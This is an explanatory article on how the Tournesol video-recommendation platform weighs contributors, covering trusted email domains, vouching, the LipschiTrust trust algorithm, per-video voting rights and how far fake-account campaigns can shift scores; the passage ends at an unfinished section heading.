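# How Tournesol decides whose judgments count: email verification, vouching and protection against fake accounts

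## Tournesol, fake accounts and trusted email domains

Tournesol is an open platform where volunteers compare pairs of YouTube videos and judge which video in each pair deserves a larger audience. Its software combines these judgments into a public score for each video. Tournesol recommends high-scoring videos on its own website and, through a browser extension, on YouTube's home page. Anyone can open an account. The project publishes its code and the comparisons that contributors agree to make public.

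Lê Nguyên Hoang, a researcher in AI security who also runs the YouTube channel Science4All, co-founded Tournesol and is its president, according to Polytechnique Insights' *Lê Nguyên Hoang*. The idea came out of five years of discussions at EPFL, the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne. In VentureBeat's *Researchers turn to crowdsourcing for better YouTube recommendations*, Hoang said he and a few friends spent a year building the platform in their spare time, then created a nonprofit, the Tournesol Association, in April 2021 to support it. Hoang objects that existing recommendation algorithms favour sensational and divisive videos, and that organised disinformation campaigns exploit the algorithms. A campaign able to manipulate YouTube could also try to manipulate Tournesol.

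### From comparisons to a score

A contributor picks two videos and moves a slider between them. *Tournesol*, the project's founding paper (Hoang, Faucon and colleagues, 2021), described a scale from 0 (the left video is far better) to 100 (the right one is), with 50 for a tie. By default the contributor answers one question, which video "should be largely recommended", and can add judgments on nine optional criteria such as reliability and clarity. The team preferred comparisons to star ratings because people use star scales differently. A mathematics video rated only by exacting reviewers might score lower on reliability than a sloppier video on another topic rated by lenient ones.

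The software first computes each contributor's personal score for each video, choosing the scores so that the gaps between them fit the contributor's comparisons. The 2021 version used the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method from 1952, in which a gap of one point means the contributor is about 2.7 times as likely to prefer the higher-scoring video as the lower-scoring one. The software then combines everyone's personal scores for a video into its global score. With many contributors, the 2021 global score came close to the median, the value with half the scores above it and half below. Later versions put strict and generous contributors on a common scale before combining their scores.

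*Tournesol* (Hoang, Beylerian and colleagues, 2022), a second paper with the same short title, reports over 7,000 contributors, 27,000 videos and 137,000 comparisons in its August 2023 version, with over 2,000 new comparisons a week. The latest numbers cover only the browser extension, whose Firefox listing showed 1,968 users in December 2025, and they don't measure how many people contribute. Tournesol released an update on 7 May 2026, so the project is still active.

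Totals like these don't show how few people contribute to any one score. By September 2024, *Tournesol (English)*, an online community that shares the platform's recommendations, had featured a video that ranked 448th of 11,145 based on 12 comparisons by 5 contributors. Even the video in 12th place had only 51 contributors. One post there lamented that contributors had compared only nine new English-language videos in the previous week.

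### The problem of fake accounts

One person with six accounts can outvote five honest contributors on a video. If the five give it personal scores of 1, 2, 2, 3 and 3, the median is 2. If someone then adds six accounts that all score the video at −5, the median of the eleven scores is −5, and the honest contributors no longer affect the result. Computer scientists call it a Sybil attack when one actor creates many accounts to gain more influence than one person should have. Such attacks are easy and common. The 2021 paper cites a report that Facebook removed 6 billion fake accounts in one year.

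A better formula for combining judgments cannot protect against fake accounts by itself. The median limits how far a minority of liars can shift the result, but it offers no protection once liars are the majority. Hoang and colleagues wrote in 2021 that no algorithmic trick protects against a majority of malicious data sources. Tournesol therefore needs information about the accounts themselves before it counts their judgments.

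Ideally, Tournesol would have proof of personhood, meaning evidence that an account belongs to a human who uses no other account on the platform. Someone who is ignorant, biased or a paid propagandist could still qualify, because the requirement concerns only the number of accounts per human.

Several existing defences require participants to commit resources in order to gain influence, rather than checking that each participant is a real person. Under proof of work, a participant's computer must first solve a puzzle that takes a lot of computation. According to a course summary from EPFL, the technique originated in the fight against spam, and Bitcoin later made it popular. Under proof of stake, participants put up money, usually in a cryptocurrency, and gain influence in proportion to it. Proof of space works similarly with computer storage.

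Hoang and colleagues reject all three in the second paper, arguing that they favour the rich, or whoever has access to cheap resources. Someone with a hundred times the hardware or coins gets a hundred times the influence. The researchers add that a very rich attacker can buy control. Both objections seem right for this platform, and the second is more serious than it first looks. A puzzle that costs a few cents might discourage a casual attacker but would hardly deter a government that wants its broadcaster's videos at the top of the list. A price high enough to deter the government would drive away volunteers, who earn nothing from comparing videos.

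The team calls proof of personhood the more democratic alternative because it treats rich and poor alike, but it is hard to provide. One approach in the EPFL summary is the pseudonym party, where people show up in person at the same time and each collect one credential. Nobody can collect two, because nobody can be in two places at once. This works for people who can attend, but Tournesol's volunteers rate videos in English, French and German from wherever they live, and few would travel to a meeting to be able to do so. In 2021 the team wrote that no reliable and scalable solution existed, and in 2023 it still described the method as notoriously hard to implement at scale.

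### The email check

Tournesol's substitute is an email address. Most people have one already, and some organisations are careful about whom they give one to. The check has three steps:

1. The contributor enters an email address and validates it.
2. Tournesol compares the domain, the part after the @ sign, with a list of trusted email domains.
3. If the domain is on the list, the contributor becomes pretrusted, which means starting out with a fixed amount of trust. If it is not, the contributor keeps the account but starts with none.

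Tournesol's *Pipeline*, a page of documentation for its scoring software Solidago, still describes each user's pretrusted status as a single true-or-false value. The software therefore treats an address from a university with tens of thousands of students the same as one from an office of twelve, although the university is likely to have many more spare or forgotten accounts.

A domain qualifies for the list if it seems "sufficiently unlikely" that someone could create a large number of fake accounts from it. This test has no numerical threshold, and it doesn't depend on whether the people at the domain are experts, honest or good at judging videos. The early examples were epfl.ch, who.int (the World Health Organization) and rsf.org (Reporters Without Borders). All three are respectable institutions, but they qualify because of how they control their email addresses. EPFL gives addresses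 to its employees and students, and an outsider who wants a thousand of them has no obvious way to get them. The 2023 paper describes such an institution as "implicitly vouching" for the people to whom it gives addresses.

The domains gmail.com and proton.me do not qualify as trusted because they give addresses to strangers, and one person can open several. A validated Gmail address therefore does not show how many other accounts its owner has. The great majority of Gmail users are genuine, but Tournesol has no way to tell them from the rest.

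Personal domains fail for a different reason. Whoever owns a domain such as my-personal-website.com can create any number of addresses on it, at almost no cost, and validate each one on Tournesol. The 2021 paper points out that even an honest owner may be hacked, and the attacker can then create the addresses instead. Tournesol therefore couldn't trust a domain just because its owner was well known and trustworthy, even if that owner were Hoang himself. It would also have to vouch for the security of every hobbyist's mail server. Hackers can break into a university's mail system too, so the two cases differ in how likely a break-in is.

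Even without hacking, the check falls short of proof of personhood. A researcher with posts at two universities may have two trusted addresses and could validate a separate account with each. The domain test allows this because it is meant to stop fake accounts by the thousand, and an occasional second account does not disqualify a domain. That is sensible for a platform concerned mainly with organised campaigns, though a second account still matters on a video with five contributors.

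### Who keeps the list

Tournesol's managers choose the trusted email domains by hand. They did so in 2021 and were still doing so in the August 2023 paper, in which Hoang and colleagues leave to future work how to govern the list "collaboratively and securely". The project publishes the list on its website, so outsiders can at least see which domains are trusted and complain about any that should not be.

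This is in tension with the rest of the project. The same paper opens by criticizing private groups and governments for designing and running recommendation algorithms unilaterally, yet here a small group decides unilaterally which institutions' members start out with trust. A university the managers have never heard of is missing from the list until somebody asks for it. One careless addition, such as a college that gives free addresses to anyone who fills in a form, would allow the kind of attack the list is meant to prevent.

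Letting contributors vote on which domains to trust is difficult because Tournesol would first need to know which voters were real people, and the list of trusted domains is its main evidence of that. An attacker who once got enough votes could add their own domains and use them to get more votes. Manual control avoids this problem but concentrates power in a few people. That seems tolerable while the list is short and public, but it would become a bigger problem if Tournesol's scores came to matter as much as the project hopes.

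### The verified-only rule of 2021

At first the consequences of failing the check were severe. Only verified contributors, those with an address at a trusted domain, affected the global scores. The 2021 formula shows what the rule protected. Leaving out the terms that concern single contributors, the software chose the global score $\rho$ of a video to make this sum as small as possible:

$$\sum_{n} w_n\,|\theta_n - \rho| + \nu\rho^2$$

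Here $\theta_n$ is the personal score that verified contributor $n$ gives the video, and $w_n$ is that contributor's weight. The first part of the sum grows as the global score moves away from the contributors' scores. The second part grows as the global score moves away from zero, so a video needs support from several people before it can score very high or very low. Tournesol set $\nu$ to 1. A contributor who had made $R$ comparisons with that video had a weight of $w = R/(3+R)$. Three comparisons gave a weight of 0.5 and nine gave 0.75, and the weight always stayed below 1.

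Under the formula, the global score can never be further from zero than half the sum of the weights. One verified contributor who compares a previously unrated video three times can raise its score to 0.25 at most, however extreme the judgments. Ten verified accounts that do the same can raise it to 2.5, which in the Bradley–Terry model corresponds to odds of about 12 to 1 over a video at zero. The formula therefore tightly limited each account's influence, but it didn't stop a person from gaining more influence by using ten accounts. The restriction to verified contributors was a blunt but effective way to prevent this, since even ten thousand accounts with Gmail addresses could not raise the video's score.

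Contributors without a trusted address got personal scores instead. The software took the finished global scores as a starting estimate, adjusted them to fit the contributor's own comparisons, and used the result for recommendations on that contributor's page. This was somewhat useful to people who had compared only a few videos, since those comparisons alone would have been a poor guide. But these contributors' comparisons did not affect the global scores.

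The 2021 paper calls email certification "still highly imperfect", because it does not guarantee the absence of fake accounts and, "perhaps more importantly", because it excludes most potential contributors. This exclusion was a particular problem for Tournesol. Hoang told VentureBeat that the main limitation "by far" was the lack of data, and the rule discarded the judgments of everyone whose only address came from a public email provider.

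The email check also affected whose judgments remained. *Tournesol, YouTube and AI Risk*, a forum post from soon after the launch, described the planned database as a collection of judgments by experts, and invited students, professors and researchers to sign in with their institutional addresses to add their views. Hoang and colleagues already expected young, male, technology-savvy people to be overrepresented, and they considered giving more voting weight to members of underrepresented groups. Extra weight could not help people whom the email check had excluded altogether, such as a retired nurse with a Gmail account.

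Changing the list could not fix this. Adding gmail.com would have let in nearly everyone, including attackers, and adding more universities would mostly have brought in more academics. Tournesol needed evidence about people without an address from a trusted institution, and the most likely source was other contributors who knew them. The 2021 paper therefore sketched a system of vouches, in which one contributor states that another account belongs to a human who uses no other account. Each email-verified account would receive a certain amount of vouching power, and an account without a trusted address could be certified once it had collected enough. (Tournesol has since also dropped the all-or-nothing rule and gives unverified contributors a limited weight.) In 2021, the team did not yet have a way to add up the vouches that would prevent a few dishonest contributors from certifying many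 fake accounts.

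## How vouches become trust scores

By August 2023 the team had an algorithm for combining vouches, called LipschiTrust. It gives every contributor a trust score from 0 to 1, based on who is pretrusted and who has vouched for whom. Vouches are easy to make, so a dishonest contributor could vouch for a thousand fake accounts, which could then vouch for one another. The algorithm therefore has to let honest vouches raise trust scores while limiting the effect of large numbers of dishonest ones.

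### What a vouch attests

A voucher states only that someone is a human with a single active account, not that the person is well informed or has good taste in videos. People can therefore honestly vouch for a colleague whose opinions they think are terrible. In the 2023 paper, Hoang and colleagues describe this as the only type of vouch so far. Tournesol records a type with each vouch, so more types could be added, and the team suggests that contributors might one day vouch for each other's degrees or expertise.

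Vouches are better evidence that an account belongs to a human than that it is the person's only account. Someone who has lunch with a colleague every week knows that the colleague is human, but has to take the colleague's word that there is no second account. If someone had two accounts, two friends could each vouch in good faith for a different one, and the calculation would not detect the conflict.

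Under the 2021 plan of Hoang and colleagues, an account just below the certification threshold would have had no influence on the global scores. If the threshold had been three vouches, the third would have taken a newcomer from no influence to a full vote. An attacker would only have needed to find the easiest way to get three. With a continuous score, a newcomer gets some credit for the first vouch, and no single vouch makes such a large difference. The algorithm's name refers to Lipschitz functions, whose output changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in their input, which rules out sudden jumps like the one at a threshold.

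### The calculation

LipschiTrust works as follows:

1. Each pretrusted contributor starts with a trust of 0.8. This starting amount is the pretrust. Everyone else starts at 0.
2. Each contributor's vouches get equal weights. If a contributor has vouched for $k$ people, each vouch has a weight of $1/(5+k)$. The 5 is the sink vouch: the software acts as if every contributor had also vouched five times for nobody, and the trust that goes to nobody is lost.
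3. For each contributor, the software multiplies the trust of every voucher by the weight of the vouch, adds up the results and multiplies the sum by 0.8. It then adds the contributor's pretrust. If the total is above 1, the software reduces it to 1.
4. The software repeats step 3 with the new scores until they practically stop changing.

The final scores satisfy this equation for every contributor $m$:

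$$\text{trust}_m = \min\Big(\text{pretrust}_m + 0.8\sum_{n} \frac{\text{trust}_n}{5+k_n},\; 1\Big)$$

The sum covers every contributor $n$ who has vouched for $m$, and $k_n$ is the number of people $n$ has vouched for. The 0.8 in front of the sum is the decay, a separate setting that happens to have the same value as the pretrust.

Suppose Alice has a university email address, and nobody has vouched for her. She vouches for Bob, who uses Gmail. Her vouch has a weight of 1/6, so Bob's trust is 0.8 × 0.8 × 1/6, or about 0.107. If she also vouches for Carol, the weight falls to 1/7, and Bob and Carol get about 0.091 each. If she vouches for five people, each gets 0.064, for a total of 0.32.

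Bob would need vouches from eight people like Alice, each vouching only for him, to overtake a pretrusted contributor who has received no vouches. If each person vouching for him had vouched for five people in total, he would need thirteen vouches. People without a trusted email address can therefore earn trust through vouching, but they need many vouches to catch up with someone whose trust comes only from an EPFL address.

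The 2023 paper and the software's documentation give the same values for these settings. Tournesol's page on this step, *Trust propagation*, gives defaults of 0.8 for the pretrust, 0.8 for the decay and 5 for the sink vouch. Tournesol lists the same values for the complete default pipeline. The website could override these defaults.

Because the pretrust is 0.8 rather than the maximum of 1, vouches can still raise Alice's score. Two vouches from pretrusted colleagues who vouch for nobody else are enough to bring her to 1. With a pretrust of 1, she would already have the maximum score and gain nothing from other people's vouches, and her single vouch would add 0.133 to Bob's score instead of 0.107.

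### Why the scores settle

The software needs to repeat step 3 because vouches can form loops. If Bob vouches for Alice in return, her trust rises a little, which raises his, which raises hers again. The increases quickly become tiny, and the scores settle at about 0.814 for Alice and 0.109 for Bob.

Hoang and colleagues explain the scores more intuitively by describing a walker moving through the network of vouches. The walker starts at a randomly chosen pretrusted contributor. Before each step, it has a 20% chance of starting again. Otherwise it follows one of the current contributor's vouches, choosing each with a probability equal to its weight, or goes to the sink. The more often the walker visits a contributor, the higher that contributor's trust. In the original example, where Alice vouches only for Bob, a walker at Alice has a 20% chance of starting again, a 67% chance of going to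 the sink and a 13% chance of reaching Bob. Multiplying that 13% by Alice's trust of 0.8 gives Bob's trust of 0.107.

The scores settle in every network, however many loops it contains. If the calculation starts from two different guesses at everyone's trust, each difference between them passes through vouches whose weights add up to less than 1, and the software then multiplies it by 0.8. The total difference therefore shrinks by at least a fifth in each round, and capping scores at 1 never increases it. Repeated rounds bring all starting guesses to the same set of scores.

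This also shows how many rounds the calculation needs. With $N$ contributors, the total error after $t$ rounds is at most $N \times 0.8^t$. For 7,000 contributors, 123 rounds bring the error below one hundred-millionth, the precision Tournesol uses. Needing so few rounds is useful because, in 2023, Tournesol did all its processing on a server with four processor cores.

### What the cap adds to EigenTrust

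LipschiTrust adapts EigenTrust, an algorithm that Kamvar and colleagues published in 2003. EigenTrust also spreads trust through a network, and developers have applied it to file sharing and message routing. It resembles PageRank, Google's original method for ranking web pages, which treats a page as important if important pages link to it. Researchers have since produced many variants of EigenTrust, but Hoang and colleagues found none they could readily use, because none guaranteed a limit on a single participant's impact.

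The cap at 1 provides this limit. A popular video maker with a Gmail address might have a thousand pretrusted fans who each vouch for the video maker and nobody else. Without the cap, the formula would give the video maker a trust of about 107. Anyone who hacked that account could pass on about 85 directly to fake accounts, and several times more through vouches among those accounts. With the cap, the video maker has a trust of 1 and can pass on less than 0.8 directly.

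This protection wastes most of the fans' vouches. Ten would have been enough to bring the video maker to the cap, so the other 990 add nothing, and the software does not redirect the surplus to anyone else. A fan who later vouches for a friend still has to divide trust between the friend and the video maker, who no longer needs it.

### How much one contributor can pass on

The main security result concerns a contributor who vouches dishonestly. Take any contributor $n$ and calculate everyone's trust twice, once with $n$'s vouches and once without them. Then add up the differences across all accounts. Hoang and colleagues prove that

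$$\text{total change} \le \frac{\beta}{1-\beta}\,\text{trust}_n^{-n}$$

where $\beta$ is the decay and $\text{trust}_n^{-n}$ is the trust that $n$ has when the calculation leaves out $n$'s own vouches. With a decay of 0.8, the fraction is 0.8/0.2 = 4. A contributor's vouches can therefore add at most four times that contributor's own trust to the network, however many accounts the contributor vouches for. Since nobody's trust exceeds 1, nobody can add more than 4.

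The proof starts from the scores without $n$'s vouches and tracks how trust spreads when those vouches are added back. In the first round, the people for whom $n$ vouched gain at most 0.8 times $n$'s trust in total, because the weights of $n$'s vouches add up to less than 1. In the second round, these people pass on part of what they gained, which adds at most 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 times $n$'s trust. The third round adds at most 0.512 times, and so on. The geometric series 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.512 + … adds up to 4, so the total gain is at most 4 times $n$'s trust. This bound holds however many accounts the trust spreads through, even if some of it comes back to $n$ through a loop. The cap can only make the total smaller.

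A dishonest contributor can get fairly close to the limit, but only with many accounts that vouch for one another. The table shows what happens if Alice, whose trust score is 0.8, vouches for fake accounts that nobody else supports. Her limit is 4 × 0.8 = 3.2.

| Fake accounts | Trust of each, without vouches among them | Total trust, without vouches among them | Total trust if all of them vouch for one another |
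|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.107 | 0.107 | 0.107 |
| 2 | 0.091 | 0.183 | 0.211 |
| 5 | 0.064 | 0.320 | 0.497 |
| 10 | 0.043 | 0.427 | 0.878 |
| 100 | 0.006 | 0.610 | 2.556 |
| 1,000 | 0.0006 | 0.637 | 3.122 |

With a thousand fake accounts, Alice controls a total trust of about 3.9, including her own 0.8. That is nearly as much as five pretrusted contributors who have received no vouches. Such an attack would still matter on a video that only a few people have compared, but going from a thousand accounts to a million would gain her almost no extra trust. The limit applies to each contributor separately, so ten dishonest contributors can pass on ten times as much. The theorem also does not limit how many fake accounts are themselves pretrusted.

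The table also shows a weakness in the settings. The sink vouch absorbs most of the trust that a typical honest contributor could pass on, but very little of an attacker's. When Alice vouches only for Bob, five sixths of the trust she could pass on goes to the sink. When a hundred fake accounts all vouch for one another, each loses only about 5% to it. Long chains of vouches therefore help attackers much more than honest contributors, who mostly gain from direct vouches.

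A lower decay would reduce this advantage. If Tournesol lowered the decay from 0.8 to 0.5, Bob's trust would fall from 0.107 to 0.067, a loss of 38%. The total trust of the hundred fake accounts would fall from 2.556 to 0.727, a loss of 72%, and the limit in the theorem would fall from four times the voucher's trust to one times that trust. But honest newcomers would lose more than a third of an already low trust score, so whether the change is worthwhile depends on how likely such attacks are.

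### Whether vouching has a cost

Tournesol needs contributors to vouch, but they may have a reason not to, because a new vouch can lower the trust of someone they have already vouched for. For example, when a contributor who has vouched for Bob also vouches for Carol, Bob's trust falls from 0.107 to 0.091. Hoang and colleagues prove that "vouching cannot decrease trust," but their proposition compares everyone's trust when a contributor makes all of their vouches with everyone's trust when that contributor makes none, a choice contributors rarely face.

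An additional vouch can even lower the voucher's own trust. If Alice and Bob have vouched only for each other, Alice's trust is 0.814. If Alice then vouches for Carol too, Bob's trust falls, his vouch for Alice becomes worth less, and her trust falls to 0.812. The loss is negligible, but it means the proposition does not hold for every additional vouch.

The sink vouch softens this effect. Without it, Alice's first vouch would give Bob 0.64, and her second would cut that in half. With it, her second vouch reduces the trust Bob gets from her by only 14%, and a sixth reduces what each of the first five people gets by 9%. Five vouches pass on 0.32 in total, whereas linear growth would give 0.53, five times as much as one vouch. The team is therefore being generous when it argues that the total grows "almost linearly" for the first few vouches, so that new vouches hardly penalise earlier ones.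 Its more cautious conclusion, that vouching is "not (too) disincentivized", fits the numbers better.

A larger sink vouch would reduce the dilution further but would make every vouch weaker. If it counted as 20 vouches instead of 5, Alice's first vouch would give Bob only 0.03, and her second would reduce that by less than 5%.

Some dilution is hard to avoid because, in the data the algorithm uses, sixty real students and sixty fake accounts can look exactly alike. A professor who vouches for sixty real students therefore gives each of them only about 0.01, although the vouches are all equally true. This gives a professor who mainly wants to help one student a reason not to vouch for the others.

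### Why trust needs a pretrusted source

Another of the team's propositions states that a contributor has a positive trust score only if a chain of vouches leads to them from a pretrusted contributor. Any such chain gives them some trust. A thousand Gmail accounts that vouch only for one another all have a score of 0, because they start with no trust and have none to pass on.

Trust also fades quickly along a chain. Even if each person vouches for only one other, every link passes on 13% of the previous person's trust. Bob gets 0.107 from Alice, a friend he vouches for gets 0.014, and that friend's friend gets 0.002. In practice, people without a trusted address need to know several pretrusted contributors personally to gain much trust. A retired nurse whose daughter works at a listed university can get a little, while someone equally genuine who knows nobody at a listed institution may get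 none. Vouching extends trust to more people, but the managers' choice of domains still largely determines who can get it.

Solidago also includes simpler ways to assign trust. One ignores vouches and gives pretrusted contributors a score of 0.8 and everyone else 0, which is close to the verified-only rule of 2021. Another, which Tournesol calls "naive", gives all users the same trust. This would include the nurse, but it would also give each fake account as much trust as a real person.

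### Whether vouchers answer for their mistakes

LipschiTrust limits the damage from a false vouch but does not punish the person who made it. Its only inputs are the contributors' pretrusted status and their vouches, so it cannot record that a vouch turned out to be false. If Tournesol's managers discover and delete a fake account that Alice vouched for, her remaining vouches become slightly stronger, because she now divides her trust among fewer people. The managers could penalise her by hand, for instance by cancelling her other vouches.

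Other systems hold people responsible for those they vouch for. On AgentVouch, a service that helps buyers judge a product's author before installing it, people vouch for an author by staking SOL, a cryptocurrency. If the author behaves badly, someone can open a dispute, and the backers can lose their stake. People who expose bad authors can earn money. The reasoning is that a trust score means little unless its backers lose something when they are wrong.

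Tournesol could hardly copy this directly, since its founders reject proof of stake for favouring the rich. It could put trust at risk instead of money, for example by lowering a voucher's score after a false vouch. This would make people more careful about vouching for strangers, but it would also punish those whose friends lied about having a second account. Someone would have to decide which vouches were false, and attackers could falsely accuse honest contributors. Many people would probably not vouch at all, which would most hurt contributors without a trusted email address.

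## How trust scores become votes on a video

Tournesol's software computes a voting right for each contributor on each video, which can be higher than the contributor's trust score. If the two were always equal, the retired nurse with a Gmail account and no vouches would have a weight of 0 on every video, as under the verified-only rule of 2021. Tournesol's users asked for people in this position to count for something. Everyone who compares a video therefore gets some voting right on it, but the software limits the overtrust, which is the weight it gives out beyond what trust scores justify.

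### The four steps

For each video, the software does the following:

1. It adds up the trust scores of everyone who has compared the video.
2. It multiplies this sum by 0.1 and adds 2. The result is the overtrust it permits on the video.
3. It looks for a minimum voting right $w$, no higher than 1, such that raising everyone below $w$ up to $w$ uses exactly the permitted overtrust.
4. It gives each contributor either their trust score or $w$, whichever is larger.

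In symbols, the minimum voting right satisfies

$$\sum_n \max(w - \text{trust}_n,\; 0) = 2 + 0.1\sum_n \text{trust}_n$$

The left side grows with $w$, so the software can find the answer by repeatedly halving the range that contains it. If even $w = 1$ leaves some of the allowance unused, everyone gets a voting right of 1.

Suppose ten contributors with a trust of 0.8 and a hundred with a trust of 0 have compared a video. The trust scores add up to 8, so the allowance is 2 + 0.8 = 2.8. Split equally, this gives each of the hundred untrusted accounts a voting right of 0.028. The ten trusted contributors keep their 0.8 each, so the untrusted group has 2.8 out of a total weight of 10.8, or about 26%. With a thousand untrusted accounts, each gets 0.0028 and the group still has 2.8. An attacker who has already created a hundred accounts therefore gains very little by creating another nine hundred,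 unless the group also includes genuine people.

Genuine people are often among the untrusted accounts that share this allowance. If the first hundred accounts belong to real Gmail users and the next nine hundred are fake, the real users' combined weight falls from 2.8 to 0.28, and the attacker gets the other 2.52. The allowance protects trusted contributors from untrusted accounts, but honest people with untrusted accounts need vouches to protect their own weight. Bob, whose single vouch from Alice gave him a trust of 0.107, would have about four times the weight of an untrusted account in the group of a hundred and 38 times the weight of one in the group of a thousand.

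Untrusted accounts get much higher voting rights when there are few of them. If one untrusted person joins the ten trusted contributors, $w$ is 0.98, and all eleven get that voting right. If four join, each of the four gets 0.7. Bob's vouch makes no difference to his voting right on this video until more than 26 untrusted accounts have compared it, because until then the minimum is at least as high as his trust score. On most videos, Tournesol is therefore close to one account, one vote, and trust scores only start to matter when many untrusted accounts compare the same video.

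The fixed 2 in the allowance gives newcomers a larger share of the total weight on videos with few ratings. The table shows how large a share a big untrusted crowd can get, depending on how many contributors with a trust of 0.8 have compared the same video.

| Trusted contributors | Sum of trust | Permitted overtrust | Crowd's share of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 2.08 | 72% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 2.24 | 48% |
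| 10 | 8 | 2.80 | 26% |
| 30 | 24 | 4.40 | 15% |
| 100 | 80 | 10.00 | 11% |
| 1,000 | 800 | 82.00 | 9% |

On heavily rated videos the fixed part has little effect, and the share approaches 0.1/1.1, or about 9%. But few videos on Tournesol are heavily rated. In August 2023 it had 137,000 comparisons and 27,000 videos. Since each comparison involves two videos, that is an average of about ten comparisons per video, often several of them by the same person. When a video has only one or two trusted contributors, a crowd of untrusted accounts outweighs them. Lowering the fixed part would reduce this risk but discard more of the judgments of real newcomers, on a platform whose main stated problem is a lack of data.

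### Half weight for private ratings

Contributors can choose whether to rate each video publicly or privately. A comparison enters the public dataset only if the contributor has rated both videos publicly. Hoang and colleagues offer the private option because contributors could face retaliation, for example for recommending a video that criticises their government or employer. They also regard private ratings as a vulnerability, since outsiders cannot audit them. If fifty accounts gave a video identical ratings, anyone who downloads the dataset could notice the pattern if the ratings were public, but only Tournesol could notice it if they were private.

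The compromise is to halve the voting right of anyone who rates a video privately, so a contributor who would have had 0.8 gets 0.4. The software also counts private contributors at half weight when it adds up trust and overtrust, which, oddly, can cancel out the reduction. Suppose the hundred untrusted accounts in the example all rate the video privately. Each uses up only half as much of the allowance, so the minimum voting right doubles to 0.056. Halving it for privacy brings each account back to 0.028, and the hundred accounts still have 2.8 in total.

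A large crowd of fake accounts can therefore keep its ratings private without losing any influence, while a pretrusted civil servant who privately recommends a video investigating their own ministry loses half of their influence. In a crowd that mixes private and public accounts, each private account gets half as much influence as a public one, but the crowd's total stays the same. The penalty for private ratings seems a weak defence against organised campaigns, and it takes the most influence from the people the private option is meant for.

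Private ratings may not stay entirely secret. In August 2023 Tournesol did not provide differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that published results reveal very little about any one person's data. If a video has two contributors and only one rates it publicly, someone who knows that person's ratings might be able to work out from the global score whether the other contributor liked the video.

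### How far votes can move a score

The voting rights then go into the calculation of the video's global score. In the 2023 version this is a median with a pull towards zero, similar to the formula of 2021. If we ignore uncertainty about the personal scores, the software chooses the global score $\rho$ that makes this sum as small as possible:

$$\sum_n w_n\,|\theta_n - \rho| + \frac{\rho^2}{2L}$$

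As before, $\theta_n$ is a contributor's personal score, but the weight $w_n$ is now their voting right on the video, and $L$ is 0.1. If everyone gives the video an enormous positive score, raising $\rho$ by a tiny amount reduces the first part of the sum by that amount times the total voting right $W$, and increases the second part by that amount times $\rho/L$. Once $\rho$ reaches $L \times W$, raising it further increases the sum. The global score therefore stays between −0.1 × $W$ and 0.1 × $W$, however extreme the personal scores are. For the same reason, the final step is Lipschitz resilient, meaning that one additional contributor with voting right $w$ can move the score by at most 0.1 × $w$, provided the other voting rights stay the same.

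Hoang and colleagues found many personal scores more than 30 standard deviations from the mean, even after the software had put contributors on a common scale. With an ordinary average, a few of these could have decided a video's score. In Tournesol's formula, however, a contributor who scores a video at 1,000 has no more influence on the global score than one who scores it at 10, as long as the global score is below both.

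For display, the software converts the result $x$ to a number between −100 and 100 with the formula $100x/\sqrt{1+x^2}$. On this scale, one full vote can move a video from 0 to at most 10, five full votes to at most 44.7, and ten to at most 70.7. Contributors get near these limits only if they agree and their personal scores are well above the resulting global score. The software also tracks how uncertain each personal score is, and a very uncertain one has little effect unless it is far from the global score, so an account that makes only one comparison will usually move a video by less than the maximum.

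### The recommendation threshold

Jakylla (2023), a member of the Tournesol (English) community, reported on 21 August 2023 that a new rule had taken effect that morning. Under this rule, every video starts with a score of 0 and must reach 20 before Tournesol recommends it, which takes at least three contributors. The developers called this a "presumption of non-recommendability".

The number three follows from the formulas. Each contributor's voting right is at most 1, so two contributors have at most 2 in total. Their score can reach at most 0.2 before the conversion, which is displayed as 19.6, just short of 20. Three contributors with full voting rights can reach a displayed score of 28.7.

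If nobody with any trust has compared the video, three untrusted accounts share an allowance of exactly 2 votes, so each gets 0.67. Three million would still have 2 in total. Anyone can create such accounts for free, but on their own they can raise a video's score to 19.6 at most, which is not enough to get it recommended.

The rule only narrowly keeps out attackers with no connection to the network of trust, and even a slight connection could get them past it. If one contributor with a trust of 0.8 joins the crowd, the allowance rises to 2.08 and the total weight to 2.88, which allows a displayed score of 27.7. The crowd can be tiny, since two Gmail accounts are enough to use up the whole allowance. The accomplice doesn't need to be pretrusted either. Bob has a trust of only 0.107, but with two untrusted accounts he could reach a total weight of 2.12 and a score of up to 20.7. Anyone who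 can get one vouch from a pretrusted contributor who vouches for nobody else might therefore, in the best case for the attacker, get an otherwise unrated video just over the threshold.

Under the 2023 formula, a video needs at least six contributors to score above 50, the level Jakylla suggested for top recommendations. Jakylla also noticed that the update had moved displayed scores towards 20. A video that had scored 60 was now at about 45, and one that had scored −25 was now at about 0. The order of the videos stayed roughly the same.

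The rise at the low end fits another change in the 2023 paper. People mostly choose good videos to compare on Tournesol, so a video in the middle of the platform's ranking is probably much better than a random one from YouTube. The software used to score both at around zero. It now shifts all personal scores so that an unrated video, which scores zero, ranks in the bottom 15%.

### From a median to a low quantile

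The 2024 version of Solidago replaced the median with the 20% quantile, the value with 20% of the voting weight below it and 80% above, and kept the pull towards zero. The change is meant to favour videos on which people broadly agree. Suppose ten contributors have equal votes, and seven score a video at 3 while three score it at −3. Without the pull towards zero, the median is 3, but the 20% quantile is −3. A sizeable minority can now keep a video from being recommended.

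This makes it harder to promote a video. In the usual calculation of a 20% quantile, a contributor who scores the video above the current value pulls that value up a quarter as strongly as a contributor who scores it below pulls it down. A recommendation still requires at least three contributors, but three enthusiastic ones may no longer be enough. The limits of 19.6 and 27.7 come from the median version, and an attacker trying to promote a video may now fall well short of them.

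On the other hand, the 20% quantile makes it easier to bury a video. Under the median, a hostile crowd needs half of the voting weight to decide the outcome, and it can get that much only if at most two contributors with a trust of 0.8 have compared the video. Under the 20% quantile, it needs just over a fifth, which it can get on any video with up to 16 such contributors. The pull towards zero still limits how far down the crowd can push the score, but keeping a video below 20 is enough to stop Tournesol from recommending it, which is presumably all that a government that dislikes a documentary would want. This is a drawback of favouring consensus for a project that worries about important topics going unheard.

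The settings for voting rights and the value of $L$ appear not to have changed since 2023. Solidago's documentation lists the same defaults: a fixed overtrust of 2, a ratio of 0.1, half weight for private ratings and an $L$ of 0.1. Tournesol's platform runs Solidago, according to the software's package page, *Algorithms for Secure Algorithmic Governance*. However, the platform could override these defaults, as it could the trust settings.

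### Who sets the common scale

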